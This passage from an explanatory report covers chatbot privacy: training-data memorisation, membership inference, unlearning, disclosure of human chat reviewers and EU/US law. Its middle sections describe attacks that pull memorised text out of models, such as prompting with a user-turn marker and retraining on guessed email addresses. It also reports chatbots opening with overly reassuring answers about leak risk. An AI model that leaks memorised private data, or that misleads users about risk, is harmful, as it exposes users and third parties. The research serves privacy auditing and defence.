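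Results from hospital records are similarly mixed. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries. People's names appeared only in the input. The researchers gave each model the text just before a name, plus the name's first letter. A model with 1 billion parameters produced the correct name 25 times before this training and 91 times after it, but the correct answers covered only 15 different names in both cases. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of correct answers fell from 83 to 48. Names in the input can leak, but many correct answers are probably guesses, and fine-tuning doesn't always increase the number of correct answers.

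### Comparisons that only a reward model sees

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater's choice reaches the chat model only as part of a score. A score contains very little information about the text it is based on, so one would expect the model to memorise little of that text.

Pappu and colleagues tested this with 6,554 artificial programming examples. Nearly half contained a file path, and in half of those the researchers inserted an invented path that looked personal, such as a folder in someone's name. They trained one model to imitate the examples and another with a reward model that had learned from them. They also tried IPO, a close relative of DPO that trains the chat model directly on preferences. The table shows how often the models reproduced the text:

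| How the examples entered training | Lines of code | Personal-looking file paths |
|---|---|---|
| **The model imitated them** | 17.6% | 50% |
| **Only the reward model saw the preferred text** | 0.9% | 0% |
| **IPO, 2 billion parameters** | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| **IPO, 7 billion parameters** | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model gave the preferred examples clearly higher scores, so the chat model's low rate of memorisation wasn't due to the reward model failing to learn them. The IPO results are harder to interpret because Pappu and colleagues used a different family of models. IPO led to as much memorisation of code as imitation did, but hardly any of the file paths. Each invented path appeared in about 15 examples, so the 50% figure may overstate the risk for a phone number that appears only once.

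Membership inference gives similar results. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, then tried to tell which pairs the model had trained on. The AUROC was 0.93 for DPO but only 0.52 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. DPO makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, which leaves a pattern that someone who knows both replies can recognise.

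On pairs of film reviews, however, the test did little better than guessing for either method (0.56 and 0.51). The model only had to learn to prefer positive reviews, which it could do without relying on particular examples. Advice to a tenant is more like the Stack Exchange answers, because no such simple rule determines which reply is better.

These experiments are fairly old and used small models, but the reason for the difference still applies. A company that worries about memorisation has some reason to prefer a separate reward model to DPO, even though DPO is simpler.

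### Prompts for reinforcement learning

A company can also use the tenant's question as a prompt for new replies and discard the original reply. Pappu and colleagues found that models memorised fewer than 0.5% of such prompts after 70 passes through the data. The rate stayed below 1% with a larger model and with ordinary text instead of code.

*From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same maths problems. A membership test had an AUROC of 0.908 after two passes of imitation, but 0.494, no better than guessing, after a similar amount of reinforcement learning. The test missed a trace that reinforcement learning had left in accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems the model had trained on and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on similar ones it hadn't.

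*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used traces of this kind to detect training prompts, scoring about 0.8 on the same measure (AUC). The method needs the model's weights and a version from before the reinforcement learning. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) trains the model further to reconstruct the text in question, and reports an average improvement of 10.7% over the next-best method.

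Models can also repeat data from reinforcement learning word for word. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got Open-Reasoner-Zero, an openly published model, to write out maths questions from its reinforcement learning data verbatim. For some questions, training had made the model about a million times more likely to produce the text, though the probability was still only about one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵, up from 10⁻¹¹). The researchers couldn't explain the increase, since the training rewards correct answers, not repeating the question.

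In this kind of training, a model may memorize its own mistakes more readily than anything else. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that this training made models much more likely to repeat false facts they had generated during it, especially on hard questions. In the tenant's case, the model might be more likely to repeat the made-up fourteen-day deadline than his landlady's phone number.

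### What does this mean for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini?

None of these experiments extracted a user's private conversation from a commercial chatbot. That is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because outsiders can't compare a chatbot's answers with its training data. If ChatGPT wrote a letter to a landlady called Keller and included a phone number, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the number came from the training data or was made up.

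Open models are easier to test. Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. They prompted the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote both a question and an answer. They then searched 939,000 training examples for the closest match. When they compared meanings instead of characters, they found at least ten times as much memorised text.

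In one of their matches, the maths question was the same but most of the answer options were different. A company protecting valuable training data would count that as a leak. Whether an inexact copy exposes a user depends on what changed. A wrong digit in Mrs Keller's phone number would protect her, but a reworded account of the tenant's job, operation and divorce could still identify him.

Commercial chatbots insert those markers themselves, so this method doesn't work on them directly. But keeping a model's weights closed doesn't fully protect its training data. Barbero and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues on extracting training data from production models.

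The most relevant test on real chats used Tulu 3, an open model trained partly on WildChat. Dai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model to recognise which WildChat conversations it had trained on. The classifier's AUROC was 0.605, meaning that given one conversation the model had trained on and one it hadn't, it would correctly pick the first about 60% of the time. Real conversations had left a weak but detectable trace, and detecting a trace is much easier than extracting the text.

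It is also unclear how companies use the conversations they collect. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, which suggests it uses the safer methods, but it doesn't say how much of this data comes from users. Google's reviewers suggest better replies, which would be natural examples for a model to imitate. Users would learn more about the risk from a company's statement of which of these methods it uses on conversations than from a general promise to protect their privacy.

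Companies can measure memorisation by planting invented secrets, known as canaries, in the training data. But the results depend on details of the test. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved a canary's eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last fifth, its median exposure, a measure of memorisation, rose from 3.7 to 13.3. When the training schedule made smaller adjustments to the model towards the end, the same move lowered exposure from 8.8 to 1.3. Canaries that appeared four times had an exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared equally often, but reached the maximum when other canaries appeared more often. A company could therefore report a low figure in good faith and still have a model that memorises other secrets.

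### Repetition, rare details and filtering

Models generally memorise text better when it appears more often in their training data. Researchers pay special attention to strings memorised from only a few examples. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains that a string is "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. A famous quotation appears in thousands of documents, but a person's phone number may appear in only one, so memorisation at a low k is more worrying.

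Removing duplicates before training helps, but it may not in the tenant's case. If he returns to the dispute in thirty chats and pastes in her email each time, the chats will differ even though her number stays the same. A low limit on conversations per user would help more, but InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user would have let all thirty through.

Repetition only partly explains memorisation. In the hospital records, how often a name appeared accounted for less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers extracted it. Models seldom memorised some of the most frequent names, which appeared in document headers and were irrelevant to the task. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

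Filtering personal details out of the training data is the most direct protection, because a model can't memorise a phone number that isn't there. But if the filter keeps missing the same unusual surname, every copy of it stays in the data.

### Can later training bring a secret back?

A model that doesn't reveal private data today may reveal it after an update. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, using email addresses from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose staff emails are public. They trained models on general-knowledge questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, the share of 200 addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 could produce within ten attempts rose from 15.5% to 37%. The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so more guessing doesn't explain the increase. They also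 refused about as often as before or slightly less, so a routine check of refusals could easily miss the change.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that an attacker can do something similar without any real private data. They had a model guess email addresses, then trained it on the guesses it gave the highest probability. In one comparison, this raised the share of real addresses it could produce from 42% to 63%. A matching model that had never seen the addresses didn't improve. The method worked much less well for random strings, so a phone number may be safer than an email address that follows a company's usual pattern. The attacker must also be able to train the model, which users of an ordinary chatbot can't do.

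Later training sometimes reduces memorisation. Pappu and colleagues found that 43–47% of memorised code examples remained after reinforcement learning. Companies therefore can't assume the risk will fall, and need to test again after each major update.

### Why deleting a chat doesn't change the model

Like opting out, deleting a chat doesn't affect models that the company has already trained. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and in simplified form the final weights are:

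final weights = starting weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here η sets the size of each step, and each g is the direction of change calculated from one batch of examples. If the tenant's chat was in the fifth batch, the company can't remove its effect just by adding g₅ back, because the fifth step changed the weights used to calculate every later step.

The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the chat. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). If the chat was used only in post-training, the company could keep the pre-trained model and repeat only the later stages, which would be cheaper. But no company could do even that every time one of hundreds of millions of users deletes a chat.

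### How far does unlearning help?

Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the result of retraining with less computation. One method, UnDial, trains a model to give lower probabilities to the words it should forget. Szep and colleagues found that it generally offered a good balance between protecting names and doing the task well. But they tested the model on different names from the ones it had been trained to forget, so the benefit came at least partly from the model becoming less likely to produce names in general. This is useful for privacy, but it isn't the same as deleting a particular person's record.

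*Position* (2026) argues that researchers often use the word "unlearning" for methods that restrict a model's behaviour without giving the guarantee that retraining does. A chatbot that refuses to give Mrs Keller's number may still have it stored. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge. Unlearning does make recovery harder in some cases. Li and colleagues' attack, for example, worked much less well after it.

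Checking whether unlearning has worked is difficult because people can ask for the same fact in many ways. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* adds that the usual tests can miss damage to closely related knowledge. For example, a model that forgets Mrs Keller might also get worse at answering questions about deposits. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns against treating audits as "deletion certificates". *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests of the model alone can't show that information is gone from connected memories or will stay gone after updates.

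Users also have no good way to verify a deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that a company owes them evidence that their data no longer affects the model. But a measurement that can tell the deleted data apart from other data could also reveal that the model once trained on it. Methods like UnDial also need examples of what the model should forget, so if the company has already deleted the tenant's chat, as he asked, it no longer has the text they need.

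For most users, the realistic remedy is for the company to train a new model without the deleted chat and retire the old one. The chat's influence should then largely disappear. This works less well if the new model starts from the old one's weights or learns from its answers. Barbero and colleagues trained new models on text they had extracted from older ones and recovered much of the original performance, so some of what a model memorised could be passed on in the same way.

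## Do people know that others may read their chats?

Most users probably don't know, though the evidence is limited. The companies disclose that people may read chats, but usually on pages that users have no reason to open before they start typing. Only users would see even a clear notice, so Mrs Keller never would.

### Where do the companies mention human readers?

Of the five chatbots Christakis compared in February 2026, only Gemini warned users in the chat interface that people may read their chats. It asked them not to enter confidential information or "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Users could read this while deciding what to type, and the word "reviewer" made it fairly clear that a person may be involved.

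| Service | Where the company mentions human readers | Warning in the interface, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | In the interface and in its privacy notice | Yes |
| **ChatGPT** | On a help page about consumer data | No |
| **Claude** | On a help page about sensitive data | No |
| **Grok and DeepSeek** | In their published documents, according to Christakis | No |
| **Meta AI** | In its privacy policy, according to Meta | Not in the comparison |

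Users who find OpenAI's page on the subject will see a clear heading, "Authorized human access to content", but the rest of the wording is harder to interpret. "Trusted service providers" could mean companies that run data centres, and "data annotation", which appears under a separate heading about storage, means little to someone who has never heard of rating. OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", but this could be read as review by software. If the tenant read all of this, he might picture an engineer opening his chat after a crash, but probably not a freelancer scoring its tone from 1 to 7.

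Other OpenAI documents draw readers' attention to the models. In its privacy policy, OpenAI (2026) gives training as its example of how it uses people's content to improve its services. On its consumer privacy page, OpenAI says that its models learn "about the world, not about private individuals" and that it tries to remove personal identifiers from training sets. These assurances address what a model might learn, so a user could believe all of them without wondering whether a person reads the chats.

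Anthropic asks users about training on a screen they can't skip, but a separate help page describes who may read their chats. Meta points to its privacy policy, although the people suing over its smart glasses allege that its advertising promised privacy. Buyers are much more likely to have seen the advertising than the policy.

### What did OpenAI change after the leak?

Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about human readers, and the company pointed to a help page only after he had published his report. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！官方承认 删了也没用* (2026), reports that the page was an FAQ at least two years old, and that OpenAI updated its help page after the leak but the text didn't mention human review.

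Stored copies of OpenAI's pages partly explain this. *How your data is used to improve model performance* is the obvious page for a user who wonders what happens to a chat. The versions from March, June and August 2026 all explain training and how to opt out of it, but none mentions human readers. In early November, *Data controls in ChatGPT*, where OpenAI explains the opt-out switch, didn't mention them either.

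A third page, *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services*, did describe human access on 28 October. OpenAI edited the page on 2 December but left that wording unchanged. The web addresses of this page and the data controls page both still contain "faq", so 凤凰网 could have meant either. Its account fits the stored copies if it meant the data controls page. Otherwise, either the article was wrong or OpenAI added the passage on human access between mid-September and late October. The passage may have been there for years.

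It isn't clear whether OpenAI changed its disclosure because of the leak. But in the summer of 2026, a user could have read the whole page on model training and decided how to set the switch without learning that a contractor might read the chats.

### What did two studies of the companies' documents find?

Jennifer King and her colleagues at Stanford studied whether Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI train on chats, what personal data they collect for this, and what choices users have. According to *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they read 28 long documents, including privacy policies, linked policies and guidance that users can reach from the chat interface. They based their method on California's consumer privacy law, which applies to all six companies.

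The researchers found that all six companies trained on chats by default and that some let human reviewers read transcripts for training. Some, but not all, said they de-identify personal information first. Companies with several products routinely combine chats with other data, such as searches and purchases. The researchers concluded that the policies lacked essential information about what the companies do.

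Christakis, by contrast, looked at what users see on screen as well as the documents. Between 1 and 23 February 2026, he collected policies, help pages, warnings, settings and product announcements for five services. Where these were vague or contradictory, he recorded the ambiguity as a finding instead of guessing what they meant. He concluded that the services showed "structural opacity" but not "a landscape of abuse".

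The Stanford team found human review at some companies, while Christakis found that all five companies he studied reserve the right to it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies covered different sets of services and asked different questions. The Stanford team looked at review for training, whereas Christakis also counted access for safety, abuse enforcement and support, so his result doesn't show that all five companies pay people to rate ordinary chats.

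Both studies measured what companies disclose. Finding out what users believe requires a different kind of study, because a user could misunderstand a clear policy or learn about raters from the news without reading any policy.

### What do users expect?

Someone who works with ChatGPT users' prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This person has seen how people write to ChatGPT but can only guess what they believe. Requests for secrecy like those Cox saw are routine, according to Tech Times UK. But some users who make them may only want ChatGPT not to mention the subject again, perhaps because they share a computer.

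Christakis calls the survey evidence thin in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article about his research. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. People who object to storage would presumably also object to a stranger reading it. Yet in a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. They also named data privacy and security as their main condition for trusting the technology. Many people may confide in chatbots because they assume more privacy than they have, but the two surveys can't confirm this because they had different respondents and questions.

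A British study found that 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. That figure doesn't measure how many users expect a person to read their chats, because someone could know about raters but misunderstand other risks.

Users could also ask the chatbot. Christakis asked all five how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would leak to other users. Each began by calling the risk very or extremely low, then recommended precautions. DeepSeek advised users to assume that others could read anything they typed. Because he asked only about leaks to other users, the answers don't show how the chatbots would describe human review. They suggest that someone who read only the first sentence of an answer would be too reassured.

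### Would a notice change what people type?

Research that Christakis cites finds that people tell chatbots intimate things at least as readily as they tell other people, partly because they feel anonymous and worry less about judgement. They might confide less if they knew that a rater could read their confession in order to judge the chatbot's reply, because they would feel less anonymous and worry more about being judged.

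But according to other work he cites, people who say they care about privacy don't consistently protect themselves when they chat. WildChat users similarly typed names, sexual preferences and a passport number, even though they had agreed to let researchers collect their transcripts. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows whether they would have revealed even more without the consent notice.

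A company could find out with an A/B test, showing half of its users the line "A person may read this chat" and comparing what the two groups typed and how many opted out. The method is familiar, since Meta ran a much larger experiment to see whether people would send more hearts. A test would be better evidence than another survey, because people often don't do what they say they would.

Disclosing less could also harm people. If the tenant decided not to ask about his operation, no stranger would read about it, but he might miss advice he needed. Christakis warns that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some people to censor themselves and avoid the most valuable uses, while others reveal too much because they assume they are safe. A good notice would therefore also tell users how to ask a sensitive question without a rater seeing it.

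### Can informed users foresee what they will reveal?

A user can knowingly accept human review and later regret it, because an early decision can cover years of chats that he couldn't have predicted. The tenant may have seen a notice while asking about pasta and reasonably decided that he didn't mind. If one in a hundred of his chats contains something he wouldn't want a stranger to read, there is a 95% chance that at least one of his first 300 does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that chats are independent, although sensitive ones probably come in clusters, for instance during a divorce.

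A user also can't foresee what others will infer from a chat. King gave Stanford HAI the example of someone who asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes. Software might classify that person as having a health problem, and she argues that the label could reach advertisers and perhaps an insurer. She offers this as a realistic scenario and doesn't document a case. A rater could draw the same conclusion from a dinner request that the user might never have considered medical information.

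Gemini's warning helps because it stays in the interface, where users can see it again when the subject becomes more personal. Christakis recommends that other providers adopt a similar notice and, where feasible, either notify users when a conversation goes to a person for review or give them a log of who has had access. With a log, the tenant would at least know that someone had read about his operation, though only afterwards.

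Christakis doesn't think warnings are enough, because a chatbot's fluency, memory and counsellor-like tone keep encouraging people to confide despite the notice against it. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising and very limited human access by default. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has made a related point about warnings shifting responsibility onto users.

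This would suit someone who opens a chat to discuss a diagnosis. It would help the tenant less, because he begins by discussing a deposit and mentions his operation only to explain why he needs the money. He or the service would have to notice that the conversation had become medical and move it in time.

### Is it enough to disclose the practice and offer a free opt-out?

OpenAI can argue that it already treats users fairly. Its help page lists the reasons people may access chats, and its data controls page explains how to opt out. Opting out is free, and users who do it keep their chat history. They can also use temporary chats. No company can display every detail of its data handling above the text box, and people would stop reading if it tried, but users who care can look it up in a few minutes.

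This is a good argument about a user who has read the consumer data page and left the switch on, but a free opt-out isn't much use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to refuse. The argument is therefore weaker for a user who read only the page about model training. That person tried to find out but missed the information because OpenAI put it elsewhere. The argument is weaker still for the many people who read neither page.

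OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", also controls both training and human review, though its name refers to neither. Users can't allow one and refuse the other, even if they would gladly let software learn from their chats but don't want a contractor to read them. Those who know only about the training may leave the switch on without realizing that it also allows people to read their chats. Gemini's notice is better, but users who turn off "Keep activity" also lose their chat history.

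A visible notice is also practical, since Google already has one. OpenAI could add a sentence beside its switch, such as "If this is on, people outside OpenAI may read some of your chats." This would be true, and users would see it while deciding. Some would then opt out, which may be one reason a company would hesitate to add it. But if a company relies on few people noticing a disclosure, leaving the switch on is poor evidence that users agree to have their chats read.

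### Children and people who share a device

Children can't legally consent to the collection of their data, as Stanford HAI points out, so an argument based on notice and choice hardly applies to them. The Stanford team found that most of the six developers weren't taking steps to remove children's input from their training data. Google had announced that it would train on teenagers' data if they opted in. Microsoft collected data from under-18s but said it didn't use it to build language models. Anthropic barred under-18s from having accounts but didn't verify users' ages, so it would presumably treat a fifteen-year-old who lied about their age as an adult.

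OpenAI says that when a parent manages whether a linked teenager's ChatGPT conversations are used for training, the teenager may not be able to change that setting. This makes sense for a thirteen-year-old who hasn't thought about privacy, but it works badly for a sixteen-year-old who writes to ChatGPT about her father's drinking. She would need him to turn off the sharing, and she might not want to explain why she was asking.

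OpenAI saves a signed-out user's choice in the browser, so one person's decision on a family computer applies to everyone who uses that browser signed out. Someone using a library computer gets whatever the last visitor chose, or probably the default if the library clears the browser between visitors. A couple who share an account also share its setting, so one of them may have agreed to human review without the other knowing. The account's memory summary could contain facts about both of them.

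### What about people who are only mentioned?

Mrs Keller has no account, receives no notice and has no setting to turn off. Neither does the tenant's wife. Her husband asked ChatGPT about getting divorced, the service may have stored that in his memory summary, and a rater could read it before he has told her. A parent who asks about a child's bed-wetting exposes the child in the same way, and a six-year-old is even less likely than Mrs Keller to find out and object.

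The warnings also don't mention these people. Google asks users to withhold what "you" wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and OpenAI uses almost the same words. The tenant may not care whether a stranger reads Mrs Keller's email, and neither company asks him to consider whether she would. A better warning would also cover other people's names and contact details. Many users would still paste in a whole email because it is quicker, but they would at least have thought of leaving those details out.

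How well a person mentioned in a chat is protected depends on which account the user has. Suppose a doctor asks ChatGPT to help with a letter about a patient. By default, OpenAI doesn't use content from a ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace to improve its models, but it does use content from a personal account. The patient has no say in which account the doctor uses, and probably doesn't know that the doctor uses ChatGPT.

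Notifying people mentioned in chats would create new privacy problems. To tell Mrs Keller that a rater had read about her, OpenAI would first have to identify her, which de-identification is meant to prevent. The notice would also reveal that her tenant had been asking for advice about her, just as a notice to the wife would reveal the divorce.

Measures that don't depend on notice therefore help them more. The Stanford team recommends that developers filter personal information from chat inputs by default, which would protect Mrs Keller's name and phone number without anyone having to tell her. The filter wouldn't hide that the tenant's landlady lives below him. When a user pastes in an email, the service could also offer to remove other people's details before storing the text. The tenant would still get his letter and could add her name himself.

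## What does the law require?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans human review of users' chats. In the EU, a company that lets people read chats must tell users who will receive their data and have a legal basis for sharing it. EU law also protects people who are only mentioned in a chat, although they seldom know enough to use that protection. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users there mostly argue that a company misled them or intercepted their messages.

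### Who is responsible in Europe?

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Most duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to use the data. For ChatGPT users in the EU, the controller is OpenAI Ireland Limited, according to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026). Anthropic also has an Irish company in this role. A labelling firm that only rates the chats it receives is normally a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

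The controller needs a contract with the processor, here the labelling firm. Under it, the firm may use the chats only as the controller instructs. The firm must bind its raters to confidentiality, get the controller's permission before hiring a subcontractor, and delete or return the data when the work ends. If someone breaks into its systems, the firm must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the break-in is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

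A labelling firm that uses chats for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. Selling copies of the chats would be a clear example. A less clear case is a firm that takes screenshots of its raters' monitors to check how long they work. The firm has chosen that purpose itself, so it may be responsible for any chat the screenshots capture.

The tenant has none of these duties when he pastes Mrs Keller's email into ChatGPT, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. But the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the service, so OpenAI can still have duties to Mrs Keller.

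### What must a company tell its users?

When a company collects data from someone, it must tell them at that moment what it will use the data for, on what legal basis, for how long, and who will receive it. It can name the recipients or describe them by category. A labelling firm counts as a recipient even if it is only a processor. Under guidelines endorsed by Europe's privacy regulators, companies that use categories should be as specific as possible, for example about what the recipients do and where they are located.

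OpenAI's European policy is much vaguer than that. Its list of vendors includes hosting, customer service, payment and web analytics companies, but not firms that rate chats. The list isn't meant to be complete, and another passage allows OpenAI to share de-identified data with third parties to improve its services. OpenAI could also point to its help page, which mentions data annotation, since companies may spread a privacy notice over several pages. But a regulator would have the better argument, because the guidelines call for the detail that is missing.

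In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who request their data are also entitled to know exactly who received it. A company may give categories of recipients instead only if it can't identify the recipients or if the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The tenant could therefore ask OpenAI which labelling firms have received his chats. OpenAI might answer that it can no longer tell which detached copies were his, and the GDPR doesn't oblige a company to re-identify data just to answer a request.

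### EDPS v SRB

In EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice largely ruled out the argument that a company can avoid the duty to inform by removing names before it shares the data.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, but didn't give Deloitte the list linking codes to people. Five people complained that the SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower court then annulled the EDPS's decision, partly because the EDPS hadn't examined whether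 Deloitte could identify the commenters.

The Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment. It first held that a personal opinion is information about its author, because it expresses how that person thinks. The tenant's complaints about his landlady would presumably count as information about him too.

It then considered pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name and someone keeps the key separately. Such data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The comments were personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They were personal data for Deloitte only if the firm had a realistic way to find out who wrote them, for instance by combining the comments with other information.

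However, the Court judged the duty to inform from the SRB's position at the time of collection, because people need the notice when they decide whether to hand over their data. The SRB knew who was commenting, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide the points it hadn't yet dealt with.

Constantin applies the judgment to OpenAI and concludes that the company had to inform users when it collected their chats, whether or not a contractor could identify the users. This is probably right about when the duty applies. Although the case concerned a separate regulation that binds only EU institutions, that regulation defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR and contains a nearly identical duty to inform, and the EU's courts interpret the two laws consistently. The judgment is less helpful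 on how much detail OpenAI must give users, because the SRB hadn't mentioned Deloitte at all, whereas OpenAI does mention service providers.

The judgment could also help labelling firms. If a firm can't identify anyone in the chats, the chats may not be personal data for that firm, in which case it would have no GDPR duties to the writers. This would be hard to establish for whole conversations, because researchers have identified some people from text without names, and filters miss some names. The developer would still be responsible, because it holds the accounts and often the original chats.

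In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR. The same package would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before such a proposal becomes law.

### Consent or legitimate interests?

The GDPR requires that users be informed and that each use of their data have a legal ground. The two grounds that matter most here are consent and legitimate interests.

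Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must actively express it, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" switch is on by default, so leaving it on isn't consent either. In its European policy, OpenAI cites its legitimate interests and those of "third parties and broader society" as the basis for training, rather than consent.

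To rely on this ground, a company must have a lawful interest, its use of the data must be necessary to achieve that interest, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. Making a chatbot more accurate is clearly a lawful interest. Necessity is harder to show for human review, because the company must explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't achieve the same result. It might be able to do that for a random sample of a few thousand chats but not for a million.

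The balancing test depends partly on what people reasonably expect. If most ChatGPT users don't expect a person to read their chats, the balance shifts against OpenAI. A visible warning like Gemini's would therefore help both users and OpenAI's legal position.

Users' expectations also matter for feedback. OpenAI relies on the same legal ground when the tenant's thumbs-down overrides his opt-out, even though he could reasonably have expected the opt-out to hold.

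When a company relies on legitimate interests, users can object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. OpenAI acknowledges this right in its policy. In principle, the tenant could use it to object to human readers while still allowing training, a choice the switch doesn't offer. He would have to write to OpenAI and explain his reasons.

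### Italy's fine

Italy's privacy regulator was the first to examine OpenAI's legal basis for processing personal data. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. Constantin reports that €9 million of this was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data before settling on a legal basis, and had told people too little about this. It also criticised the company for failing to report a data breach in March 2023 and for not checking users' ages. It ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign, including advertising on Italian television and radio.

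The decision was about training and didn't address contractors who read chats. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court, so the decision shows how one regulator read the GDPR and shouldn't be taken as settled law. The Italian regulator also passed the file to its Irish counterpart, because OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Dublin during the investigation. The Irish regulator would normally lead a European case about Project Lily.

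### Health, sex and religion

The GDPR has a stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes information about a person's health, sex life, religion and political opinions. Companies may not use it unless an exception applies, and having a legitimate interest isn't one. The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Another covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but someone who confides in a chatbot hasn't done that.

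This is a serious problem for human review because sensitive details are scattered through ordinary chats, as when the tenant mentions his operation while asking about his deposit. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects mixed data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Applied strictly, that would make it very difficult to train on chats or have raters read them without users' explicit consent.

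Courts don't always apply the ban that strictly. In May 2025, in an urgent procedure, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, although some of those posts were bound to contain sensitive details about the users or other people. Because the posts were already public, a company that sends private chats to contractors would have a weaker case, although it could cite its filters as evidence that it tries to protect people.

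The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would also create a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in AI developers' datasets despite efforts to remove it. Companies would probably not need this exception if the current rules clearly allowed this.

### Sending chats abroad

European rules still apply to data sent outside Europe. A company can send data freely to a country whose protection the European Commission considers adequate. In the United States, this covers only companies that have joined a special framework. For most other destinations, companies use standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the recipient to European standards. OpenAI and Anthropic use both methods.

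If a labelling firm in the Philippines logs in and reads a chat stored on a European server, European regulators treat that as a transfer, so these rules still apply. The company must also check whether local law would prevent the firm from keeping its promises under the clauses, for example by giving the police broad access. The clauses let the people affected enforce many of these promises, but the tenant would need to know which firm to sue and would probably find it easier to complain in Germany about OpenAI.

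### The American lawsuit over human review

On 16 September 2026, two days after Cox published his report on Project Lily, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI. According to Law360, their main allegation is that OpenAI misled users about how private their chats are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. The suit is a proposed class action, meaning that the two want to represent other users but need a court's permission. The plaintiffs have not proved their allegations in court.

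This case is easy to confuse with two others from the same year. Amargo Couture sued in May on behalf of Americans who had typed queries into ChatGPT's website (*Class Action Complaint*, 2026). According to CyberMaterial, she alleges that tracking code on the website sent chat topics, user identifiers and contact details to Meta and Google. The other case, described in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, is about children.

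| Filed in 2026 | What OpenAI allegedly did | Is it about human review? |
|---|---|---|
| **13 May** | Sent information about chats to Meta and Google through tracking code | No |
| **16 September** | Let workers at outside companies review millions of chats without consent | Yes |
| **13 October** | Trained models on sensitive data from millions of children without valid consent | No |

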